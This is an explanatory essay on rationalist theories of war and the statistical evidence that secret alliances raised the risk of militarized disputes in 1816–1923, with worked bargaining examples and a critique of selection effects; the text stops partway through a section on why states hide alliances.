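# Hidden capabilities, secret alliances and the onset of war: what the statistical evidence shows

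## How could hidden military strength cause a war, and why is this hard to test?

War costs both sides lives and money, yet governments that could have struck a bargain sometimes fight. One of the most influential explanations rests on hidden information. A government knows something about its own army, plans or allies that its rival does not know, the rival therefore demands too much, and the two end up in a war that both would have avoided had they shared the facts. Ramsay (2017), in *Information, Uncertainty, and War*, a review of the theoretical work, counts this as one of the two major causes of costly conflict. (The other is the commitment problem, the inability to promise credibly to keep a bargain after the balance of power has changed, which becomes acute when power shifts fast.)

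The historian Geoffrey Blainey gave an early version of the idea in *The Causes of War*, arguing that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. He attributed the disagreement largely to national moods and self-deception. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked whether leaders who weigh costs and evidence sensibly could also disagree in this way and go to war. Much of the later research starts from his answer.

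### Why a settlement usually exists

In Fearon's example, two players have to divide $100. If they fail to agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each ($50 minus $20), so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than a fight. The same logic applies when the odds are uneven. If A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B (as shares of the prize), A does better than war with any share above p − c_A, and B does better whenever A's share is below p + c_B. The gap between those limits, called the bargaining range, has a width of c_A + c_B whatever the value of p. A gets better terms if it is stronger, but terms acceptable to both sides exist either way. The result assumes that the prize can be divided and that leaders have no taste for gambling, and Fearon thinks neither assumption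 is particularly restrictive.

If each player feels sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. This is an extreme case of mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. A small excess over one only narrows the bargaining range, but the range closes once the excess is larger than the combined costs of war as a share of the prize.

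Nationalist emotion or the difficulty of forecasting a battle could lead sensible leaders to hold estimates that cannot both be right, but neither explains why leaders who reason perfectly from what they know would do so. The remaining explanation is private information, which is something one side knows about its own strength or will to fight that the other side does not. Fearon argues that private information alone is not enough to explain war, because both sides would gain by sharing what they know, agreeing on the odds and avoiding the losses of war. The explanation must also show what stops them from doing this. Fearon's answer is the incentive to misrepresent, a reason to overstate or hide one's strength, which makes plain statements about it hard to believe.

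### An example with numbers

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100 to each of them. War costs each of them 10. B would win a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong. B knows which it is, but A knows only that B is strong with probability q. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

A weak B expects 30 − 10 = 20 from war, so it accepts 20. A strong B expects 60 − 10 = 50 and holds out for 50. A therefore has only two offers worth considering. Offering 50 satisfies both types and leaves A with 50 for certain. Offering 20 leaves A with 80 if B is weak, but a strong B refuses, and A then gets what a war against a strong opponent is worth to it, 40 − 10 = 30. On average the low offer brings A

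80(1 − q) + 30q = 80 − 50q,

which is more than 50 whenever q is below 0.6. Below that point A takes the risk, and war comes only if B turns out to be strong.

| q | A's estimate of its own chance | Sum with a strong B's 0.60 | A offers | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 20 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 50 | 0 |
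| 0.8 | 0.46 | 1.06 | 50 | 0 |

At q = 0.3, A estimates its chance of winning at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61, and a strong B estimates its chance at 0.60. The sum, 1.21, exceeds 1 by slightly more than the combined costs of 0.20, so no split of the 100 at stake can give both sides what they expect from fighting, which is 51 for A and 50 for B.

In the row for q = 0.5, A expects 45 from war and a strong B expects 50. That leaves 5 to spare, so A would rather hand over 50 than fight. It still offers only 20, because half the time B is weak and accepts. The low offer is therefore worth 55 to A on average, more than the 50 it would keep by making the higher offer. War can happen without A wanting it, as long as A thinks the chance of a better settlement is worth the risk that B will fight. Theorists call this the risk-return trade-off.

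Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, analyze the same model and give a general formula for the threshold. It equals the gap between B's two chances of winning, divided by the sum of that gap and the combined costs of war, which here is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If war cost each side 20 instead of 10, the threshold would drop to about 0.43 and A would be less willing to risk war. They count A as optimistic when q is below the threshold, which is a stricter standard than requiring the two sides' estimates of winning to add up to more than one. At q = 0.8, for example, the estimates add up to 1.06, but there is still peace because A thinks B is likely enough to be strong that it offers the 50 a strong B would accept. A weak B also gets 50, which is 30 more than it would have settled for.

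More information can make war between A and B more likely. Suppose q starts at 0.7, where A offers 50 and nobody fights. A then receives an intelligence report that B is probably weak, and q falls to 0.2. A is now more certain than before, but it is also willing to offer only 20, so the chance of war rises from zero to one in five. Fey, in a 2015 conference paper, finds the same effect in a model of rational learning, where new information reduces uncertainty but also changes the demands that states make.

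Theorists disagree over whether two fully rational states can both be optimistic on the eve of a war. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that they cannot, because a state that sees its rival willing to fight should infer that the rival is strong and settle. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this conclusion depends on assuming that either state can impose peace on an opponent that prefers war, and that without this assumption, optimism on both sides produces war.

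The single take-it-or-leave-it offer is a simplification, and a better negotiating procedure can remove the danger of war only in some cases. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) studied all possible procedures when both sides have hidden information. When that information concerns only the costs of war, some procedures keep the peace. When it concerns military strength and the costs of war are low, no procedure that leaves each side free to walk away can guarantee peace.

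### Why a strong state does not simply say so

In the example, a strong B could prevent the war by saying it is strong, if A believed it. A would then offer 50, which leaves B no worse off than fighting and leaves A 20 better off. But a weak B has a reason to make the same claim, because being believed would raise its share from 20 to 50. Since both types would claim strength, A learns nothing from the claim and does not change its offer. Fearon proves a general version of this result for statements that have no downside for the state making them. An act that does have a downside can carry more information, provided a weak state would not want to copy it. Fearon's examples include mobilizing troops and signing alliance treaties. But many such acts also carry a risk of war.

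States also hide strength. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff told the imperial council that decided for war that Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Together, the two sides' estimates of their own chances came to nearly 150 percent, so at least one side was too optimistic. Japan had a far better intelligence service, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that few outsiders had seen fight. They could not simply tell the Russians this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder. The Tsar and his advisers, confident of their position, made no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria.

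Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, questions whether strength is so hard to disclose, pointing out that soldiers and leaders have often found credible ways to reveal their capabilities without giving up much. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. A treaty is among the easiest military secrets to show, so when one stays secret, it is more likely because a signatory wants it hidden than because it can't be credibly revealed. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, offer a reason to hide strength. In their models, two states start with no private information and must decide how much to arm. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

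### Private information and outcome uncertainty

Outcome uncertainty is the two sides' shared doubt about who would win, which is different from the problem of hidden strength. In the $100 example, a fight is a coin toss, which is as uncertain as a two-sided contest can be, but the players can still settle because both know the odds. If A and B both know the odds are even and fighting costs each of them 10, they could agree on any split from 40–60 to 60–40.

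A can also be unsure of B's strength when there is no outcome uncertainty. If the example is changed so that a weak B is sure to lose and a strong B is sure to win, anyone with all the facts could name the winner in advance. A still does not know which B it faces, and it will gamble on a low offer whenever q is below about 0.82. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, trace outcome uncertainty to chance in fighting and note that scholars disagree about whether it leads states to miscalculate or makes them cautious. In the simplest bargaining model, it has neither effect.

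### What the theory predicts

The main prediction is that, for a given visible balance of forces, two states should be more likely to fight when one is stronger than the other believes. Visible strength should mostly change who gets what. In the example, a strong B gets 50 from a well-informed A and a weak B gets 20, and neither type of B fights.

The prediction describes a tendency, which may be weak. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, study crises in which both sides have hidden information and either can start a war on its own. They construct one case in which both sides expect to do better by fighting but stay at peace, and another in which both are pessimistic but fight. In the second case, each side fights because its decision matters only if its rival is not already attacking, and a rival that holds back probably has a weakness.

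Hidden strength should also affect how long wars last. If a war starts because the two sides' estimates of military strength differ, battles should gradually correct those estimates, and the sides should be able to settle once they converge. Wars should therefore last longer when the estimates start far apart or when fighting reveals little.

The two-type example cannot produce a long war, because A learns B's type as soon as B refuses. Adding a third type makes a long war possible. Slantchev and Tarar consider a B whose probability of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, again with costs of 10 on each side. If A assigns a probability of one third to the middle type and somewhat below 0.4 to the strongest, it first offers 15, which only the weakest type accepts. After a refusal, A still thinks the middle type is likely enough that it would offer 40 if it could make a second offer. The strongest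 type would refuse that as well.

A secret might therefore matter for one prediction and hardly at all for the other. For example, if a secret ally joins the fighting on the first day, the alliance is no longer hidden, so it could help to start a war without prolonging it. In the theory, governments also exchange serious offers while they fight, but Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, observes that virtually all wars contain long periods in which the combatants only fight.

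### Why testing is hard

Kenkel and Ramsay (2016), in *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*, say researchers have to tie three quantities to observable facts: military strength, the cost of fighting (or resolve), and what each side believes beforehand. Researchers can partly infer strength from budgets and troop numbers, but they have little comparable evidence of beliefs. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, measured leaders' certainty directly, using more than 850 texts from declassified documents on 44 Cold War crises. However, all of these crises involved the United States, and few other governments have opened comparable records.

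It is circular to infer that two states were both optimistic from the fact that they fought. If the war is the only evidence of their optimism, no war could count as evidence against the claim that optimism causes wars.

Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that governments build whatever they can see into the bargain. If B visibly doubles its army, A raises its offer, and the larger army changes the terms without creating a reason to fight. What turns a crisis into a war must then be something the governments could not see beforehand, and a researcher who has only their information cannot see it either. In the worked example, A has already taken q into account when it makes its offer, and below 0.6 B's type determines whether there is war. The "error term" in Gartzke's title is the part of an outcome that a statistical model's measured variables leave unexplained. On this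 view, a researcher can identify which pairs of states will almost surely stay at peace, and what makes war more or less likely among the rest, but cannot predict which of the remaining pairs will fight.

Gartzke thought this favored large samples over case studies, since the same conditions will lead to war in one case and peace in another. Part of that advantage rested on an error in the 1999 paper. In one proof, A's cost of war is 20 and B's cost lies anywhere between zero and some upper limit C. The proof seemed to show that exactly half of such crises end in war, a figure that a statistician could have checked against history. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, found that the proof had left out A's own cost of fighting, which makes A more careful. The correct probability is 1/2 − 10/C, or 30 percent when C is 50 and 25 percent when C is 40. Since nobody can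 measure such costs well, nobody knows which rate of war would confirm the model. Even a prediction about direction, such as that states with higher costs should fight less, becomes doubtful if those states also tend to face different kinds of opponents.

The remaining option is to compare pairs of states that differ in how much they hide from each other, which Gartzke allows for. He is more skeptical of using facts that came out later, because a government could not have acted on what it did not know. That objection applies to A in the example but not to B, which knew its own strength all along and whose refusal starts the war. A historian who later learns what B was hiding therefore learns something about why B acted as it did. Bas and Schub rely on this kind of secret when they use secret alliances to measure hidden strength.

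Any such comparison has a further problem, which is that states choose how much private information to have. They have an incentive to keep rivals guessing, and Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa point out that governments also choose how much to learn about their own forces, for example by holding military exercises, whereas standard theories treat what each side knows as given. States that make this effort may differ from other states in ways that affect how often they fight.

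### The data

Statistical studies of the question usually analyze dyad-years, each of which is one pair of states observed in one year. France and Germany in 1905 form one row of the data, and the same pair in 1906 forms another. With 40 states there are 780 pairs, and so 780 rows for each year, while 200 states make 19,900. Most of these pairs have neither the means nor any reason to fight each other, so researchers often keep only the politically relevant dyads, pairs of states that are neighbors or include at least one major power.

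Studies usually measure conflict by counting militarized interstate disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of force between states, up to and including war. The Correlates of War project, an academic record of conflicts since 1816, compiles the list of disputes. Wars are rare, so counting disputes gives a study more cases to learn from. But a dispute may be very far from a war. A strong state can even use a naval demonstration to show its strength credibly and get its terms without fighting. A link between hidden strength and disputes is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than a link with wars would be.

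Researchers measure visible strength with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the same project. A state's CINC score is its average share of the world total on six measures: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A score of 0.10 means that the state holds about a tenth of the world's measured resources. Two states with similar scores are at power parity. A rival can roughly count soldiers and steelworks, so researchers use the scores mainly to hold the visible balance constant while they look for the effect of something hidden. Their alliance data come from the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) data set, which records what alliance treaties promise and whether they were secret.

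The standard tool for relating these things is logistic regression, a method for outcomes that either happen or do not. It takes the probability P that a pair has a dispute in a given year, turns it into odds, P/(1 − P), and fits the equation

log[P/(1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are characteristics of the pair, such as the ratio of their CINC scores or whether they share a border. Each coefficient b gives the change in the logarithm of the odds when its x rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A positive coefficient means that disputes become more likely. Each estimate comes with a standard error, and when a coefficient is about twice its standard error or more, researchers usually call it statistically significant: if the true effect were zero, chance would produce an estimate that large less than one time in twenty.

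The size of a coefficient is harder to interpret than its sign, because its effect on the probability of a dispute depends on how likely the dispute already was. In a logistic regression, a coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. For a pair of states with a 0.5 percent chance of a dispute in a given year, this raises the chance to about 1 percent. For a pair already in a tense standoff, it could raise the chance from 50 to about 67 percent.

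## Are disputes more common when a state has stronger secret allies than its rival expects?

Between 1816 and 1923, two states were more likely to begin a dispute in years when one had stronger secret allies than the other had reason to expect. *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (Bas and Schub 2016) estimates that this mismatch raised the yearly chance of a dispute from 2.7 percent to 4.3 percent. The study was the first systematic test of mutual optimism to measure directly what states were hiding.

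In the study, hidden strength comes from third parties. When A and B quarrel, each government has to guess which other states would join in, and on which side. If B has a secret treaty with a third state, C, then B knows something about its own strength that A does not.

### Why a secret ally can stand in for a secret weapon

Secret alliances are easier to study statistically than secret weapons or war plans. A new gun or war plan may leave few records, and nobody can say how many divisions a good plan is worth. A treaty has a date, signatories and terms, so once historians have found it, they know roughly when it applied. The strength it adds can be measured in the same units as the rivals' own strength, because the ally has its own CINC score.

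Bas and Schub took their treaties from the ATOP data set. They found 36 wholly secret alliances with offensive or defensive obligations, signed between 1815 and 1956, which is over 20 percent of all alliances with such obligations. A defensive obligation commits a state to fight if its ally is attacked, and an offensive one commits it to fight even if its ally attacks first. Version 5.1 of ATOP covers alliance agreements signed up to 2018, according to the Quality of Government Institute.

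Secrecy looks much more common in *Secrecy among Friends* (Kuo 2020), which classes more than 80 percent of alliance ties between 1870 and 1916 as partly or completely covert. The two figures are compatible. Kuo includes public treaties with secret clauses, and he counts ties between states, so a single treaty among three states makes three ties. His figure also describes the decades when secrecy was at its height, while Bas and Schub's covers about 140 years. Outside 1870–1916, Kuo finds that covert military treaties were nearly nonexistent. In his later book, *Following the Leader*, he writes more broadly that nearly all alliances before the First World War were secret, but by the article's count this cannot be true of the early nineteenth century. Most of the evidence from secret alliances therefore comes from one period, in which, as Kuo notes, conservative autocracies dominated.

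Bas and Schub consider a measure of hidden strength useful only if the strength is private and its holder has a reason to hide it and expects to be able to use it.

Secret treaties were not always hidden from rivals, who had spies and were sometimes told about the treaties by the governments that signed them. Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's treaty with Austria, which was aimed at Russia and stayed formally secret until 1888. A record of what treaties say therefore cannot fully show who knew about them.

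The second condition is puzzling, because a treaty can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. *The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith 2025) offers an explanation based on a formal model. An alliance makes its members stronger, but news of it also reveals whose side they are on. If A thinks C is a friend, for example, A would learn from a public treaty between B and C that C is an adversary. In the model, states keep their alliances secret when there is enough uncertainty about who is aligned with whom for this second effect to dominate. Bils and Smith use the same logic to explain why secret alliances had virtually disappeared by the Cold War. There was less doubt about where states stood in a world of two blocs, and nuclear weapons made alliances better deterrents, so states had less need to hide them.

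Kuo explains secret alliances more by a state's relations with its allies than by its relations with its rivals. When a state with secret partners signs a public treaty with another state, the old partners suspect that the new one matters more. They press for later pacts to be secret too, and the more secret partners a state has, the harder it becomes to sign a public treaty. If this is right, B might hide its treaty with C to keep another ally happy, even though showing it to A could prevent a dispute. The treaty would still be private information, so the test could still use it, but B's motive would differ from the one in Fearon's theory, where states hide their strength to get an advantage over a rival.

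The third condition depends on whether allies join the war. Earlier research had suggested that they do so only about 25 percent of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) pointed out that many treaties apply only in specified circumstances, so an ally that stays out of a war its treaty doesn't cover has not broken a promise. Counting only the wars that treaties covered, it found that states kept their commitments nearly 75 percent of the time, and Bas and Schub rely on this estimate. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* uses updated data covering two hundred years and finds that about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by a war were fulfilled. It finds lower reliability after 1945, but that matters little for a test that ends in 1923.

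These rates are for alliances in general. A secret ally might be more likely to break its word, since few outsiders would know it had done so. But B's behavior in a crisis depends on what it expects C to do, and B is unlikely to have signed the treaty if it expected nothing from C.

### From treaties to a sum of two probabilities

To turn treaties into a measure of optimism, Bas and Schub work out how each government would judge its chances in a war with the other. Each one adds up its own side, which consists of its own CINC score and the scores of its allies, both public and secret. It then adds up the other side as far as it can see it, using the rival's score and the scores of the rival's public allies. A state allied with both drops out. The government's estimate of its chance of winning is its own side's share of the total:

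chance of winning = own side / (own side + visible strength of the rival's side)

If neither government has a secret ally, both use the same numbers and their estimates add up to one. A secret ally of any size raises the sum above one.

Suppose A has a score of 0.10 and B has 0.08, neither has public allies, and C, B's secret ally, has 0.06. A sees only B's 0.08 and puts its own chance of winning at 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. B counts C as well and puts its own chance at 0.14 / 0.24, or about 0.58. The two estimates add up to about 1.14. B's estimate is correct, given what the treaty promises, so mutual optimism in this sense can arise when only A is misinformed.

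The calculation assumes that C is certain to fight. If B thought there was only a two-thirds chance of this, its estimate would fall to about 0.54 and the sum to about 1.09.

A careful government would not assume that its rival has no secret allies at all, so Bas and Schub also calculate the estimates with a prior, meaning a belief held before any specific evidence comes in. Each government assumes that 2.8 percent of the capabilities of unaligned states are secretly on its rival's side. Suppose that, as far as A can tell, unaligned states hold 0.40 of the world's capabilities. A then adds 0.028 × 0.40, or about 0.011, to B's side, and its estimate of its own chance falls to

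0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08 + 0.011) ≈ 0.523.

B knows that C is not unaligned, so its pool is 0.34. It adds about 0.010 to A's side and gets

0.14 / (0.14 + 0.10 + 0.010) ≈ 0.561.

The sum is now about 1.08. The table shows how it changes with the size of the secret ally.

| Score of B's secret ally | Sum without the prior | Sum with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.005 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
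| 0.021 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.060 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| 0.120 | 1.22 | 1.17 |

With the prior, two states with no secrets are slightly pessimistic, because each fears hidden allies that the other does not have. If B has a secret ally with a score of 0.005, the sum stays below one, because A already allows for a hidden score of 0.011. The sum exceeds one only when the ally's score is above about 0.021. This threshold is nearly twice A's allowance because the ally must also offset B's worry about A's possible allies.

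A quicter check is to compare two products. The estimates add up to more than one exactly when the product of the two sides' actual strengths is larger than the product of the strengths their rivals credit them with. Here the first product is larger, at 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.0140, while the second is about 0.1095 × 0.0912 = 0.0100.

Nobody knows whether a state with twice its rival's CINC score has exactly twice its rival's chance of winning. If the chances depended on the squares of the scores instead, the sum in the example without the prior would be 1.27, not 1.14. But the two products used in the shortcut would rank in the same order, so the example would still count as optimistic. The classification of a pair as optimistic is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how optimistic it is, as long as the chances of winning depend only on the ratio between the two sides' strengths.

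The 2.8 percent assumption is weaker. By Kuo's count, secrecy was very rare in the early nineteenth century and dominant by its end, so a government in 1890 had good reason to be more suspicious than one in 1830. If both governments in the example assumed that 10 percent of unaligned capabilities were secretly against them, the sum would be 0.97 and the pair would not count as optimistic. The pair stops counting as optimistic at about 7.7 percent. A uniform percentage also doesn't account for the possibility that a government suspected one state and trusted the rest.

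A sum above one should not by itself produce a war. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting, some division still satisfies both until the sum reaches 1.20. Below that, the danger of war comes from the risk-return trade-off. The threshold of one is best read as separating pairs of states with more hidden strength than expected from pairs with less.

### How much more often disputes began

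The main sample has 24,886 dyad-years from 1816 to 1923, or about 230 pairs of states in an average year. The two estimates add up to more than one in 8.1 percent of these dyad-years (roughly 2,000).

The outcome is whether a militarized interstate dispute began between the two states that year. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, a summary of the published article, Bas and Schub count only states that were in the dispute from the start. Otherwise, a secret ally that joined a fight under its treaty would add new pairs of disputing states to the data, and the treaty would seem to cause disputes that it had only widened.

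The regressions control for the two states' relative power (near equality is itself a rival explanation of conflict), how close they are to each other, how democratic each is, and whether they already have an alliance. For an otherwise similar pair, optimism raises the yearly probability of a dispute by 1.6 percentage points, from 2.7 percent to about 4.3 percent. The 90 percent interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.8 to 2.5 points. The logistic regression coefficient is roughly 0.48, which means that optimism multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 1.6.

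This is a rise of about 60 percent over the baseline, or one or two extra disputes per hundred pairs each year. About 96 out of 100 optimistic pairs still have no dispute in a given year. If each year carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one dispute in ten years would be about 24 percent for a pair without optimism and about 36 percent for an optimistic pair.

At a rate of 2.7 percent, the roughly 2,000 optimistic dyad-years would have produced about 54 disputes, and at 4.3 percent about 87. The difference is some 30 additional disputes in more than a century, with a range of about 16 to 50. Applying the same two rates to the whole sample gives around 700 disputes, so optimism about secret allies would account for about one in twenty. This calculation is rough because it treats the estimated rates as averages for the entire sample. Even if hidden allies caused all the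 extra disputes, almost all disputes would need another explanation. Hidden strength of other kinds, which this test does not measure, could be part of that explanation.

The 2,000 dyad-years also amount to far fewer than 2,000 independent observations. They come from at most 36 treaties, an average of more than 50 per treaty. If two states sign a secret pact and each has 20 potential opponents, five years of the pact can produce 200 dyad-years. Anything unusual about those two states in those years affects all 200. Clustering standard errors by pair of states, a common correction, would only partly solve this, because one treaty appears in many pairs.

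### A weaker result when the size of the optimism is measured

Bas and Schub also use the sum itself, instead of only whether it is above or below one. If optimism causes disputes, greater optimism should presumably cause more disputes. With the prior included, the effect is much weaker. Chicago Policy Review reports that moving the sum from 0.8 to 1.3 raises the yearly probability of a dispute from 2.6 percent to 3.1 percent. This increase of half a percentage point is about a third of the effect in the yes-or-no version, and it takes a very large change in the sum to produce it. In the worked example, a secret ally stronger than A itself raises the sum only from 0.94 to 1.17.

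One reason may be that the sum partly measures how large the two states are compared with the rest of the world, which is a poor guide to how much they misjudge each other. Suppose that neither state in a pair has secret allies and that unaligned states hold 0.40. If both are small states with scores of 0.005, each government fears hidden opposition of 0.011, more than double its rival's visible strength, and the two estimates add up to only 0.47. If both are great powers with scores of 0.15, the estimates add up to 0.96. Much of the variation below one can therefore reflect relative size rather than secrecy.

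In theory, two pessimistic governments can settle easily, so making them a little less pessimistic should change little. The risk of a dispute should rise only once hidden strength is large enough to make one side's demands unacceptable to the other. A single slope fitted to sums from 0.8 to 1.3 therefore averages the range where the risk should barely change with the range where it should rise. A sharper test would use only pairs with sums above one and check whether those at 1.3 have more disputes than those at 1.05. If they did not, hidden strength would be a less likely explanation, and some other trait of states with secret allies a more likely one.

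Errors in the record of secret treaties could bias both versions of the test. Chicago Policy Review suggests that the effects may be understated, because the data leave out undiscovered secret alliances and secret provisions in public ones. If treaties were missing at random, the effects would usually be understated, because some optimistic pairs would end up in the comparison group and make the two groups look more alike. But treaties may not come to light at random. The Bolsheviks published the tsarist government's secret agreements after taking power in 1917, in the middle of a war that Russia was losing. If defeat and revolution open archives, historians will know more about the secrets of states that fought than of states that stayed at peace, which would make secret alliances look more dangerous than they were.

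Secret alliances may also affect states that have none. In Bils and Smith's model, their existence makes public alliances less effective deterrents. If this is right, secrecy also causes some disputes between states without secret allies. Comparing pairs of states that have secret allies with pairs that don't misses this effect, because the effect raises the number of disputes in the comparison group.

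### Disputes and wars

The results so far concern disputes, most of which never become wars. Bas and Schub also ran the test on only those disputes in which a state used force, and they report that their robustness checks strongly support the main finding. This test excludes threats and displays of force but still includes very small incidents, such as seizing a ship. The Correlates of War project, by contrast, calls a conflict a war only once about 1,000 people have died in battle.

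The project lists about 45 interstate wars that began in 1816–1923, or about one for every fifteen of the estimated 700 or so disputes in the sample. The true ratio could be somewhat different, since a war with several original participants involves more than one pair of states, and some wars may have been fought by pairs outside the sample.

With only 45 wars, the sample would be unlikely to show an effect on war even if one existed. If wars were spread evenly over the dyad-years, between three and four would fall in optimistic dyad-years. If optimism raised the risk of war by 60 percent, as it did the risk of disputes, the expected number would be about six. But chance alone would produce six or more about one time in six, so a researcher who found six could not tell a real effect from luck.

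More disputes do not necessarily mean more wars. During a dispute, B may reveal its ally or C may declare itself, and A can then back down. Secret alliances could therefore lead to more confrontations while making each one less likely to end in war. For example, the 60 percent increase in disputes would produce no additional wars if one dispute in 24 became a war among optimistic pairs, compared with one in 15 among the rest. Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with the crisis over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1908, which ended without a war.

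## Did secrecy cause the disputes, or did states that expected conflict choose secrecy?

In January 1859 France and the Kingdom of Sardinia, the forerunner of united Italy, signed a secret alliance against Austria. They wanted a war, from which Sardinia was to gain Austrian territory in northern Italy and France was to receive Savoy and Nice. The French emperor, Napoleon III, insisted that Austria look like the aggressor, so Sardinia armed and waited for a reaction. In April Austria sent an ultimatum demanding that Sardinia disarm. Sardinia refused, and the war began within days.

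The allies signed the treaty because they had already decided on war, but in a table of dyad-years the case looks like a hidden ally causing a conflict. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when states that choose secrecy already differ from other states in how likely they are to fight. The case doesn't rule out mutual optimism, though, because Austria might have withheld its ultimatum if it had been certain that France would fight.

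Bas and Schub's estimate implies roughly 30 additional disputes in about 2,000 optimistic dyad-years, and those years come from at most 36 treaties. If states had signed most of those treaties to prepare for one dispute each, such cases would account for the whole result, even if secrecy had no effect.

A milder difference between states could have the same effect. Suppose that half of the optimistic pairs, but only a tenth of the others, contain a state that wants its neighbors' territory, and that this nearly triples a pair's yearly chance of a dispute. The optimistic pairs would then have about 60 percent more disputes than the others, which is what Bas and Schub found. Their controls for power, distance, democracy and existing alliances would remove only the part of this difference that those four factors account for.

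### Five checks

Bas and Schub reran their model with narrower samples and narrower definitions of a secret ally. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into a yearly chance of a dispute, using the same 2.7 percent baseline throughout. The true baseline probably differs between samples, so the column is only a rough guide to the size of each effect.

| Version of the test | Coefficient | Effect on the odds | Chance of a dispute |
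|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | about 0.48 | × 1.6 | 4.3% |
| Without states that had recently signed | 0.38 | × 1.5 | 3.9% |
| Defensive treaties only | 0.36 | × 1.4 | 3.8% |
| Only pairs with an allied member | 0.44 | × 1.6 | 4.1% |
| Allies pledged to fight the rival | 0.31 | × 1.4 | 3.6% |
| Allies not pledged to fight the rival | 0.83 | × 2.3 | 6.0% |

Dropping recent signers removes cases like 1859, when fighting began three months after the treaty, and lowers the coefficient by about a fifth. If states preparing an immediate attack had produced the entire result, the coefficient should have fallen to around zero, so this check is fairly good evidence against the crudest version of the selection argument. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that states chose secrecy because of long-standing expectations of conflict. France and Russia, for example, concluded their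 alliance in the early 1890s because both feared Germany, and they still feared it twenty years later.

Counting only defensive treaties leaves out pacts that openly provide for an attack. But a government that expects to be attacked also looks for allies, and it may be right. A treaty's wording also doesn't always reveal its purpose. French help in 1859 depended on Austrian aggression, which sounds defensive, but the allies met that condition by provoking Austria.

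States with allies of any kind may quarrel more than states without them. Restricting the sample to pairs in which at least one state has an ally barely changes the coefficient, so this difference explains little of the association between secret alliances and disputes. The association could still reflect other differences between states that hide their alliances and states that publish them.

### Why would an ally that owes no help matter most?

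In Bas and Schub's estimates, the odds of a dispute rise by a factor of about 1.4 when a state's secret ally has promised to fight the particular rival, and by about 2.3 when the ally has no such obligation. If hidden strength causes disputes, the effect should be largest with the first kind of ally and small with the second.

Secret allies with no obligation to help are close to a placebo, because their alliances should have little or no effect. Their estimated effect is more than twice as large as that of the allies who owed help. The gap between the two coefficients, 0.52, is about four times the standard error that the main estimate's interval implies (0.13). However, each group contains fewer secret allies than the full data, so part of the gap may be chance.

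The pattern could still be consistent with hidden strength. A rival has the most reason to look for treaties aimed at itself, and the signatories may have a reason to tell it about them as a warning. A treaty aimed at another state might therefore be better hidden from the rival.

An ally can also be useful without fighting. Under the Austro-German treaty of 1879, each state owed the other full military help against Russia. If another power attacked, the ally owed only benevolent neutrality, according to *Austro-German Alliance*, a newspaper report on the treaty's publication. The report took this other power to be France. With Austria-Hungary friendly, Germany could leave its southern border lightly guarded and send more troops west. If France didn't know this, it would have underestimated Germany, even though Austria-Hungary had not promised to fight France.

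A simpler alternative is that ambitious or insecure states both collected secret allies and got into disputes, whoever the opponent was. The coefficient of 0.83 would then mostly measure how quarrelsome these states were. The lower figure for allies pledged against the rival could reflect the same quarrelsomeness, partly offset by deterrence when the rival suspected these alliances. This would explain both numbers without mutual optimism, and I know of nothing in the five checks that rules it out.

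Comparing the same pair of states before and after one of them signs a secret treaty with an ally would help separate the two explanations. If Austria-Hungary's disputes with Serbia were as frequent before it gained a secret ally as afterwards, the treaty did not cause them. This method rules out causes that stay constant for a pair, such as an old territorial quarrel, but not a change that produced both the treaty and the dispute, such as a new government bent on expansion. Ruling out such changes would require assigning secrecy at random, which researchers can do in a laboratory but not with real treaties.

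### Why states hide their alliances

The direction of the bias depends on why states choose secrecy. In Bils and Smith's model, they choose it when there is enough doubt about who is aligned with whom.

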